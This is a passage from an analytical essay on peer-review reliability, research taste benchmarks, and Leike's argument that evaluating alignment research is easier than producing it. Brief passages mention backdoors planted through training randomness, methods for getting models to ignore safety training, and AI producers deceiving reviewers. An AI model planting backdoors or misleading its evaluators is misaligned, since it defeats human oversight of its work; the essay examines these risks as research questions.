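An obvious remedy is to average more reviews. Judging how much this helps requires distinguishing *reliability*, how far independent judgements of the same work agree, from *validity*, how far a judgement reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

Take the earlier model of a judge's score, but leave out the shared error *b*, so that only independent personal errors remain. If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

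*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With Bornmann and colleagues' figure of 0.34, four reviews together have a reliability of 1.36 / 2.02, or about 0.67. By the same formula, the Norwegian funders, which currently use 3 to 5 reviewers per application, would need 8 to 14 to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

Under these assumptions, the correlation between the average score and true quality is the square root of the reliability. For four reviewers that is √0.67, or about 0.82. A correlation that high would be very useful, but it is an upper limit, because the calculation counts everything the reviewers have in common as a perception of quality.

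They may have other things in common, such as a liking for fashionable topics or a dislike of papers that criticise standard methods. Suppose that half of the variation they share comes from biases like these, unrelated to quality. The reliability figures stay exactly the same, but the scores become much less valid:

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Correlation with true quality, no shared bias | Correlation with true quality, half of what they share is bias |
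|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The figure of one-half is only an illustration. Cortes and Lawrence give the extreme case of two committees that choose papers by the length of their reference lists. The committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless. Cortes and Lawrence also see some merit in inconsistency. If committees are going to make mistakes anyway, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no kind of paper loses out every time.

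From the 2014 data, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in individual scores, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, reflects opinion that other reviewers do not share. They regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But by the formula, if single reviews had a reliability of 0.5, the averages of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 implies a single-review reliability of about 0.29, much closer to the figures for journals and grants.

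This may be because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, as those on the mock NIH panels did. Their scores would then share something that the other committee's scores lacked, which would be counted as quality in the estimate.

### Do the scores predict anything?

To test whether reviews are valid, researchers must compare them with an outside measure, and they have mostly used citations, which are a flawed one. Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 414 papers it had accepted. The correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared at other good venues. For these the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

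Among the accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was the reviewers' stated confidence, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and makes a paper easier for others to use. They conclude that the reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

The citation figures give some support to the conclusion that bad papers are easier to recognise than good ones, although accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation. The agreement figures don't support it. In 2021 a second committee confirmed 85% of rejections and 49% of acceptances, but committees drawing lots would have confirmed 77% and 23%. Both of the real figures are about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

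*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This gap calls for similar caution, because agreement is easier to reach on whichever verdict is more common.

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from the NIH. An analysis of about 137,000 grants that it funded between 1980 and 2008 found that when a grant's score was one standard deviation worse, the resulting papers received about 15% fewer citations. This held even between applicants with similar publication records from similarly ranked institutions, so the reviewers were apparently doing more than rewarding a good CV.

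Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds anything below that. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. They also tested how well the scores distinguished the more productive half of the grants from the less productive half. The result was 0.54, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations.

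These results are compatible. The average grant in the original analysis led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43 citations, which is small next to the standard deviation of 574. A small average advantage is useful to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but it barely helps in choosing between two strong applications. Neither analysis can show how well reviewers recognise bad proposals, because most of the rejected projects never took place.

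### Mistakes or differences of opinion?

Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them is plainly wrong. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, some disputes turned out to involve an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that only one committee had noticed.

Many other disputes were over papers near the borderline. In 48% of the responses, the area chair said the paper could have gone either way and there was no real disagreement. If such cases count as agreement, the committees disagreed about 16% of papers instead of 23%. In another 45% of responses, the area chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the chair concede that the other committee had been right. These percentages are rough because the survey covered fewer than half of the disputed papers and people are often reluctant to admit mistakes.

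Reviewers can also agree on how rigorous and significant two papers are and still disagree about which is better. Suppose two reviewers both give the invented deception paper from the start 8 out of 10 for rigour and 4 for significance, and both give a rival paper 5 for rigour and 8 for significance. The first reviewer puts three quarters of the weight on rigour and the rest on significance, so the deception paper scores 7 and its rival 5.75. The second reviewer reverses these weights, so the deception paper scores 5 and its rival 7.25.

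Cortes and Lawrence think some of the inconsistency at NeurIPS may have arisen because reviewers had to combine several criteria into one overall score and weighted them differently. They suggest collecting a separate score for each criterion and letting the programme committee decide how to weight them. That would make the decisions more consistent, though the committee would still need some reason to prefer one set of weights.

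People disagree even about papers they know well. The 2021 chairs asked authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. When two people had co-written the same two papers, they disagreed about which was better about a third of the time.

Some researchers regard low agreement as healthy. A statistician and a biologist, for example, should notice different things about a clinical trial. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar's view that too much agreement is a sign that the reviewers were badly chosen and some are redundant. They also quote Liv Langfeldt, who argues that low agreement may show that a panel represents a wide range of views about what is valuable.

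This is a reasonable defence of disagreement within a committee, but a weaker one of disagreement between committees. If two committees each include a good range of views and weigh them sensibly, they should usually reach similar decisions. At NeurIPS, a paper accepted by one committee had about an even chance of being rejected by the other, which does not seem to make good use of anyone's expertise.

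Hesselberg and colleagues offer a way to separate the possibilities, using three types of "noise" from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. *Level noise* comes from some reviewers being harsher than others on everything. *Pattern noise* comes from a particular reviewer's reaction to a particular kind of proposal, and *occasion noise* comes from the same reviewer judging differently on different days.

Correcting every score for the reviewer's general harshness or leniency (level noise) would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement therefore arises from how particular reviewers respond to particular applications. Some of that may reflect considered differences about what good research is, but some may be occasion noise, meaning that the same reviewer would score the same application differently at another time for no considered reason. Funders could estimate how much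 is occasion noise by giving reviewers the same application again some months later. The Norwegian data do not include such repeat reviews.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, argue that expert disagreement often reflects real diversity of judgement. They tried to make a language model reproduce the scores nine experts had given to business proposals. Adding an expert's own account of their criteria made the model's predictions worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words. The same result could occur if the experts were inconsistent or described standards they did not really apply, and the model's small size could also have contributed. The experiment gives little reason to prefer Lin and colleagues' explanation.

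### Disagreement among alignment researchers

In the essay that praises NeurIPS reviewers, Leike also writes that the alignment research community "largely disagrees about whether any conceptual piece constitutes real progress". Conceptual work means arguments, definitions and ways of framing a problem, as opposed to experiments or proofs. Leike says the best available proxy for progress in such work is whether other researchers think there has been any, but he calls this proxy "pretty flawed".

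This is one experienced researcher's impression from 2022, not a measurement, but it fits the measurements above fairly well. A typical NeurIPS paper has an experiment or a theorem for reviewers to examine. A conceptual paper often has neither, so its readers must judge mainly whether the idea is important. The 2014 NeurIPS reviewers made a similar judgement when they separately rated whether each paper might have a major impact. The two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their overall scores. Leike's use of the NeurIPS figures is therefore least convincing for conceptual alignment research, which is the hardest kind to judge.

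Some of the disagreement probably comes from different beliefs about what makes AI dangerous. A researcher who worries about AI systems that deceive strategically may think the car-seller experiments in the deception paper have little to do with the real problem. A colleague who wants to develop methods on simple cases first may see them as a sensible start. Both could accept every number in the paper and still disagree about whether it was progress, so rerunning the experiments more carefully wouldn't settle the matter.

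Leike suggests getting round this by asking people who already work on a research agenda to judge work on it. The essay's example is embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. If an AI system wrote papers that researchers in that area considered real progress, Leike thinks this might count in its favour. These judges would probably agree more than the whole field does, because they share assumptions about what the problem is. For the same reason, their agreement would do little to persuade someone who thinks the agenda is mistaken.

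Leike's preferred solution is to choose a metric and improve it step by step, for example by making it harder for people to provoke unsafe behaviour from a model. Researchers can then agree on whether the metric has improved, but Leike acknowledges that they still disagree about whether such metrics "really point in the right direction".

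## Is research taste a skill that can be tested or a preference?

Unlike reviewers of a finished paper, researchers deciding what to work on next have no results to read, so they rely on taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides taste into strategic choices (which problem to work on) and tactical ones (how to approach it).

Good research taste can mean skill at predicting which ideas and experiments will succeed. That skill can be tested by comparing a researcher's predictions with the results, much as one would test a weather forecaster. Taste can also mean a preference for qualities the researcher values, such as elegance, practical use or surprise, and no result can show that such a preference is mistaken.

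A simple formula separates the two. Suppose a researcher rates each possible project by

Σ *P*(*o*) × *V*(*o*),

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P*(*o*) is the chance the researcher gives each outcome and *V*(*o*) is how much the researcher values it. Results can test *P* but not *V*.

For example, a researcher could run the car-seller experiment from the invented deception paper, or try to work out what it means for a language model to intend something. The researcher gives the experiment a 60% chance of success and values success at 1. The theory has a 10% chance, but its success would be worth 5. Multiplying chance by value gives the experiment 0.6 and the theory 0.5, so the researcher prefers the experiment. A colleague might prefer the theory because they put its chance of success at 20%, or because they value its success at 10. Either way, the theory scores 1. If similar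 attempts have succeeded a fifth of the time, that supports the 20% forecast, but no success rate could show that the theory is worth 10. Someone who knows only which project the colleague chose can't tell whether the colleague made a different forecast or has different values.

### What scientists value

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, described three criteria of scientific merit in *The Republic of Science* (1962). The first is plausibility. Polanyi recalled a letter in *Nature* reporting that the lengths of pregnancy of animals from rabbits to cows were whole-number multiples of π. The evidence was ample and the fit was good, but the journal had printed the letter as a joke. No scientist would have spent a day checking the claim, because nothing known about animals made such a law credible.

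The second criterion, scientific value, combines accuracy, importance to the rest of science, and the interest of the subject itself. A field can make up for weakness in one of these with strength in another. Polanyi thought living things more interesting than the lifeless matter that physicists study, but physics compensates with greater accuracy and broader theories. The third criterion is originality, which Polanyi measured by how much a discovery surprises other scientists.

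These criteria conflict, because plausibility and scientific value favor work that fits what scientists already believe and care about, while originality favors work that challenges it. Polanyi thought science needed both pressures, although the first had worked against him. During the First World War, he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Other scientists dismissed it for decades because it seemed to contradict what they knew about the forces between atoms, but it turned out to be largely right. Polanyi still defended their caution, because journals that took every implausible claim seriously would soon fill up with nonsense.

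Judging plausibility is mostly forecasting, because an implausible claim is one that scientists expect to fail. Finding a subject interesting is much closer to a preference, since no experiment could show that beetles are more interesting than quarks.

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn explained how scientists can share values and still choose differently. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a lecture from 1973, Kuhn listed five features of a good theory:

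- **Accuracy:** its consequences agree with observation.
- **Consistency:** it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
- **Scope:** it explains more than the facts its author designed it for.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads to new discoveries.

Each value is imprecise. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy was no simpler than Ptolemy's for calculating where a planet would appear, but it gave a simpler explanation of the broad pattern of the planets' movements. The values also conflict. Consistency counted against Copernicus because the accepted physics of the time gave good reasons to think that the earth stood still.

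Kuhn concluded that these values influence a scientist's choice between theories without determining it, and he thought this was useful. If every scientist followed one rule, they would all abandon an old theory at once, or all stay with it. Because they weigh the values differently, some take up a new idea early while others keep improving the old one, which spreads the risk.

Kuhn was writing about choices between theories, but his argument applies at least as well to choices between projects, where there is less evidence to limit disagreement. The argument doesn't make every choice a matter of preference, though, because judging something fruitful means predicting what it will lead to, and scientists can be wrong about that.

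### The same proof in a different year

Opinion of a result can change even when nobody finds anything new about it. In November 2026 Yupan Liu posted an AI-assisted proof that QIP(2) = PSPACE. QIP(2) is the class of problems for which an all-powerful prover can convince a sceptical checker who has a quantum computer by exchanging only two messages. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Complexity theorists already knew that three messages were enough to cover all of PSPACE, and Liu proved that two are enough.

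A few days later, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that as recently as 2025 this result would have been one of the year's top complexity results, but that he had needed a reminder that "it had even happened". In the same few days, OpenAI and Anthropic had released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI had settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices.

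Liu's proof was as correct as it would have been a year earlier, and it answered the same question. But it was less original by Polanyi's measure, because AI systems were solving so many old problems that one more solution surprised people less.

"One of the top results of the year" is a ranking, and any result drops in a ranking when better ones appear. This doesn't show that the importance of a result is only a matter of opinion. Aaronson didn't say that the theorem mattered less, only that it had been easy to forget in an extraordinary week. Still, funders, prize committees and readers with limited time mostly need rankings. A list of the best complexity results, drawn up in 2025 as an answer key for taste, would have been out of date within a year even if it had no mistakes in it.

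### Scoring ideas before and after the work

If taste is a forecast, researchers' opinions of an idea should predict how well it turns out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in natural-language processing in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written either by a human expert or by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the projects from 1 to 10. Other experts had already scored the same ideas as proposals.

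| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started ahead on all four measures but finished behind on all of them. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' larger drop in scores was statistically significant on every measure. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the larger drop, because reviewers judged that both groups of ideas were implemented equally faithfully and with equally good code.

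The comments suggest a better explanation. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that success was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

Si and colleagues report that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI ideas, proposals that scored higher on excitement tended to score lower than the others once executed. Some of this weakness must come from noisy reviewing. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.67, the earlier estimate for four reviewers, even a perfect forecast would produce a correlation of only 0.67. But noise does not explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so much further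 as a group. The reviewers of the proposals apparently shared an error that extra reviewers would not have removed.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because nobody had changed the methods. A finished paper may make it easier to see that a method resembles earlier ones. Or reviewers may give higher novelty scores to projects they like for other reasons.

The answer key in this study was reviewers' opinion of the finished work, which is better informed than their opinion of a proposal but doesn't show whether anyone later found the work useful. All the ideas were about prompting language models and were designed to take no more than three months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the comparison between human and AI ideas may no longer hold, though the finding that experts misjudged proposals is less likely to be out of date.

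### Predicting which of two ideas will work better

Experiments can provide a less subjective answer key. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to read descriptions of both methods and predict which had performed better on more of the original paper's benchmarks.

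Wen and colleagues gave 45 NLP pairs to 25 researchers, five for each topic. The majority verdict of the five was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best researcher on each topic scored 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same questions, which inflates the figure. They also trained a version of the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a search tool for papers. It scored 64.4%, and 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs.

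The system judged 29 pairs correctly and the experts 22, a difference of only seven, so the direct comparison is less decisive than the percentages suggest. However, the system faced a stricter test. It answered each question twice, with the ideas in the opposite order the second time, and Wen and colleagues counted it as right only if it chose the winner both times.

The experts also agreed with each other less than it first appears. An individual's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement among NeurIPS reviewers. But each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would each match it about 69% of the time.

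These experts, most of whom had published on their topic, spent about nine minutes on each prediction. They might have done better with more time, or on projects they had chosen themselves. Still, the result is a reason not to trust a quick sense of which idea will work, even in one's own field. The experts also tended to favor mathematically complicated ideas, which misled them when the simpler method was better.

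A harder trial used 33 comparisons from then-unpublished projects in the study by Si and colleagues. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

Using benchmark results as the answer key removes the need to ask reviewers which method won. But the results don't show whether doing well on those benchmarks matters. They also come almost entirely from published papers, which leaves out most of the ideas that failed so badly that researchers abandoned them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on the same task, takes its winners from public leaderboards, so it has much the same gaps.

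### Choosing experiments

Researchers run an experiment, learn from it and choose another, rather than stopping after one prediction. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems and people do this on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The model under test only plans experiments and interprets their results. A second AI model, the same one every time, writes the code and runs the experiments for up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for taste. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

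They define a model's taste by how efficiently it uses computing time:

compute multiplier = (hours the expert needed to reach a score) / (hours the model needed to reach the same score).

The multiplier compares how long an expert and a model take to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert finishes with that score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

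Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

This is strong evidence that part of taste is a skill, and that AI systems now have a good deal of it. A program computes a numerical score on test data that the researcher, human or AI, never sees, so no reviewer's preferences affect the result. Research problems that can be graded this way are *outcome-gradable problems*.

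Models seem to do better when they know how they will be scored. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models and told them only that a score existed. The models' multipliers fell to 49% and 40% of their earlier values. With so few tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the experts did not attempt this version. But most researchers have to work out for themselves what to measure, so the ordinary TasteVal score probably overstates how much of a model's advantage would carry over to their work.

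The models also had lapses that an experienced researcher would notice. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different results. The best models' error was about halfway between that minimum and the error from guessing that the next score would equal the last one.

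None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the better work from both groups combined or adapted known methods, so the tasks may offer little reward for deeper originality. The tasks also don't test strategic taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems.

### Learning taste from citations

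Testing strategic taste requires an answer key for which problems were worth choosing. Citations are the usual proxy, with the faults described earlier. *TastyBench*, for example, ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations.

The largest attempt comes from Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, each from the same field and period, in which one paper had clearly more citations. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, a more powerful general model, scored 81.6% without this training.

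The skill carried over to papers from 2025, which were newer than any in the training data, and to pairs in which one paper had received higher scores from conference reviewers. Training still helped when both papers were linked to the same researcher, so the models had not just learned to recognise famous names.

Tong and colleagues define taste as a model's ability to forecast other people's preferences, drawing on the philosopher David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Their definition therefore involves both skill and preference. A bookseller can predict very well which novels will sell without having any view about which are good. Similarly, a model could reach high accuracy by learning which topics are fashionable.

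Abstracts reveal little about whether the experiments were sound, so the model's success must come mostly from the appeal of the topic and the claims. Tong and colleagues also kept only pairs with a clear difference in citations, so the answer key contains no close calls. They acknowledge that the key can miss papers whose influence comes late. The 2025 papers had had little time to gather citations, and highly novel work tends to look worst in that early period.

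Tong and colleagues next used one of their judges to train a second model to propose research ideas. A panel of three AI models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried the ideas out. The AI ideas in the study by Si and colleagues looked best before anyone tried them, so we can infer little about how untested proposals would turn out from which ones a panel prefers.

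### Why safety researchers disagree about proposals

Some tests use researchers' preferences as the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, researchers' preferences matched each other 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of answers with a large difference in score, on which they estimate that experts agree 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred answer in 60% of these pairs.

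A model that did well on these pairs could stand in for a researcher in the clearer cases. But the filtering removed most of the pairs on which researchers disagree, where a good judge would be most useful. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that correctly disagreed with the researchers would lose marks.

The recorded discussions are more informative about what taste is. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of progress differently. Another 32% came from misreading, unclear text or not knowing about earlier work.

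In terms of the formula above, researchers disagreed about *P* roughly as often as about *V*, and made plain mistakes more often than they disagreed about either. The sample is small and the categories are rough, but if they are close to right, evidence and careful reading could in principle resolve about half of these disagreements. About a fifth would remain even if the researchers expected exactly the same results.

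### Do reviewers mark down novel proposals?

Polanyi's tension between plausibility and originality affects how reviewers decide what to fund. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues measured this effect in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), using a competition for research proposals at a leading American medical school. They had 142 researchers each score 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a total of 150. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier literature.

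Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because specialists can see more of what might go wrong. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the novel proposals probably didn't score lower because they got harsher reviewers. But they might have been worse in ways that the keywords did not capture.

Reviewers sometimes like ideas that seem new to them. In the study by Si and colleagues, they rated the AI proposals as both more novel and more exciting than the human ones. A reviewer who would reward a fresh twist on a familiar kind of idea may still be put off by an unusual combination of keywords. AI reviewers may have a different weakness, since *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites evidence that AI-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and give less attention to novelty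 than expert reviews do.

Boudreau and colleagues had no results to compare the lower scores with, so the scores may reflect a correct forecast that most highly novel projects fail, rather than a bias. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel articles are more likely to become very highly cited, but this does not refute the reviewers because it covers only projects that succeeded well enough to be published.

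Even accurate forecasts would not settle which proposals to fund. Suppose a safe proposal has a 60% chance of producing something worth 1, and a novel one has a 10% chance of producing something worth 10. The novel proposal has the higher expected value, 1 against 0.6, but a reviewer who mainly wants to avoid failures will prefer the safe one. A funder who finds that reviewers mark down novelty needs to know whether they are forecasting badly or want safer research than the funder does. Evidence about how past projects turned out could correct bad forecasts, but if the reviewers want safer research, the funder has to tell them how much risk to accept.

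## Is checking a piece of work easier than producing it?

Experts disagree about finished papers and often misjudge proposals, but their opinions may still be worth the time they take. A reviewer spends a few hours on work that took its authors months. Anyone who has plenty of people or machines to produce research but few experts might therefore do best to use the experts as judges.

Leike built a plan on this idea in 2022, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. The core of the argument is short:

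- In most fields, people can evaluate work with much less effort than it takes to generate it.
- Alignment research is like those fields.
- So people could leave the generating to AI systems, spend their own time on evaluating, and make faster progress than by doing the research themselves.

The conclusion also holds only if bad work rarely gets past the evaluators, or is harmless enough that someone can correct it later.

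### The everyday examples

Leike claims that checking work is generally easier than producing it, and gives examples from five areas: formal problems, games, consumer products, jobs and academic research. Leike argues that a game worth watching has to be easy to evaluate, so that spectators can see who is ahead, and hard to play, so that the best players are far better than the spectators. Comparing two smartphones is also much easier than building a better one, even on vague qualities such as how nice they are to hold.

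Employers spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If their judgements were worthless, companies that skipped them would save money and outcompete the rest. For academic research, which Leike concedes is notoriously hard to evaluate, the evidence is the agreement between NeurIPS committees.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was not convinced by this list in *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* (2023). He argued that anyone can see when a chess player has lost a queen, but judging a close position between experts takes nearly as much skill as choosing the next move. Shoppers can compare phones, but he asked whether it is easier to build Twitter or to work out what it does to its users and to society. Among products, Leike himself makes an exception for nutritional supplements, because buyers can't measure the ingredients without expensive laboratory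 equipment and many supplements don't contain what their labels claim.

These examples suggest that evaluation is easy when the judge cares about something visible and immediate. But they may be a biased sample, since people choose to watch games they can follow.

Mowshowitz also objects to comparing the hours spent producing work with the hours spent checking it. Painting a house might take 20 hours and judging the colour 20 seconds, but hardly any of the 20 hours went into choosing the colour. Much of the time spent on a paper similarly goes on routine work, so a reviewer who needs a hundredth of the time has not necessarily found the thinking a hundred times easier. That seems right about difficulty, but someone who delegates a project saves the routine hours too, so comparing hours still matters to Leike's plan.

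### Where Leike grants that checking is harder

Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Similarly, anyone can *hash* a photo of a dog, which means turning it into a short code that nobody can practically reverse, but telling whether a given code came from a photo of a dog is very hard. This is because the checker doesn't have the photo. If the producer hands it over, the checker can hash it again and compare the codes in moments.

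Researchers can often do the equivalent by sharing their data, code and failed attempts. Suppose the invented deception paper reported only the best of 20 training methods its researchers had tried. The researchers would know that the drop from 40% to 10% was partly luck. Readers wouldn't know this from the paper alone, but they could find out quickly from the full record.

Sharing helps less if the producer wants to mislead. Leike gives the example of a *backdoor*, a hidden weakness that lets someone control a model's behaviour. A programmer can plant one by manipulating only the randomness in training, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it.

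Leike also asks how much of the advantage is left when the evaluator can't use real-world feedback. If a program might be dangerous, the reviewer can't run it to see what happens. Leike thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw in it.

Leike treats the examples as a strong hint, but not proof, that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. The exceptions weaken that hint when the producer may be trying to deceive reviewers.

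### What P ≠ NP would show

The most precise support for the general claim comes from computer science. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) summarises the P = NP question as whether a computer can also solve in polynomial time every problem that it can verify in polynomial time.

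Suppose a host has 60 wedding guests, three large tables and a list of pairs who refuse to sit together. The host can check a seating plan by going through the list, which has at most 1,770 pairs. To find a plan by trial and error, the host may have to try a large share of the 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, possible arrangements. Cleverer methods exist, but no known method is fast for every guest list. The task is a version of graph colouring, which is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a method that was always fast would lead to a fast method for every other problem in NP.

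Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. If they are right, there are problems whose solutions are quick to check but, in the worst cases, slow to find. Leike adds that the gap also shows up in practice, with the algorithms people have tried on such problems.

Proving that P ≠ NP would not fully settle whether checking work is easier than producing it. The result would concern the hardest cases, so a host with a typical guest list might still find a plan in minutes. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be very slow, since *n*¹⁰⁰ is a fixed power of *n*. Most importantly, the result would apply only to problems for which somebody has written down exactly what counts as a solution. Searching for a proof of limited length is such a problem, because a computer can check each step of a fully formal proof. Nobody has written down exactly what makes a theorem worth proving, so the result would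 not cover that judgment.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that NP is a hand-picked sample, because it is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would therefore support the claim that checking is easier than producing only among such problems, which is much weaker than a general rule.

Wentworth's counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Even one program can be hard to predict. A program could search the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt only if such a number exists, so predicting whether it halts means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

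No checker can always tell whether a program halts. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. People can still prove things about particular programs, and CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, rejects the inference from these results that verifying software is hopeless.

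Wentworth's comparison is also uneven, because the programmer writes one program of their choice while the checker must be able to judge any program. A programmer who needs to *know* that the program halts has to check it too, and can give the checker the reasons, for example that the program contains no loops. The checker then has only part of the programmer's job to do.

For a question with a single right answer, it is even possible to put a limit on the cost of checking:

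*E* ≤ *G* + *c*,

where *E* is the cost of evaluating an answer, *G* the cost of working out the answer and *c* the cost of comparing two answers. A checker can always ignore the proposed answer, solve the problem independently and see whether the results match.

Research seldom has a single right answer. Two good papers on deception might look nothing alike, so a reviewer who could write one might still be unable to tell whether the other was good. Researchers also don't need to know that a paper is good in order to write it. They can be sincerely mistaken, in which case their work never included the check that the reviewer has to make. So the rejoinder shows that the halting example doesn't compare like with like, but it doesn't show that reviewing research is easier than doing it well.

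### Hidden faults in ordinary things

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* extends the objection beyond mathematics. On Wentworth's reading, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, thinks checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth disagrees, and expects that close study would show almost any household object, such as a keyboard or carpet, to be worse than it needed to be. The buyer would gladly have paid to fix the fault but didn't know to look for it, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. Wentworth expects alignment research done by AI systems to go wrong in the same way.

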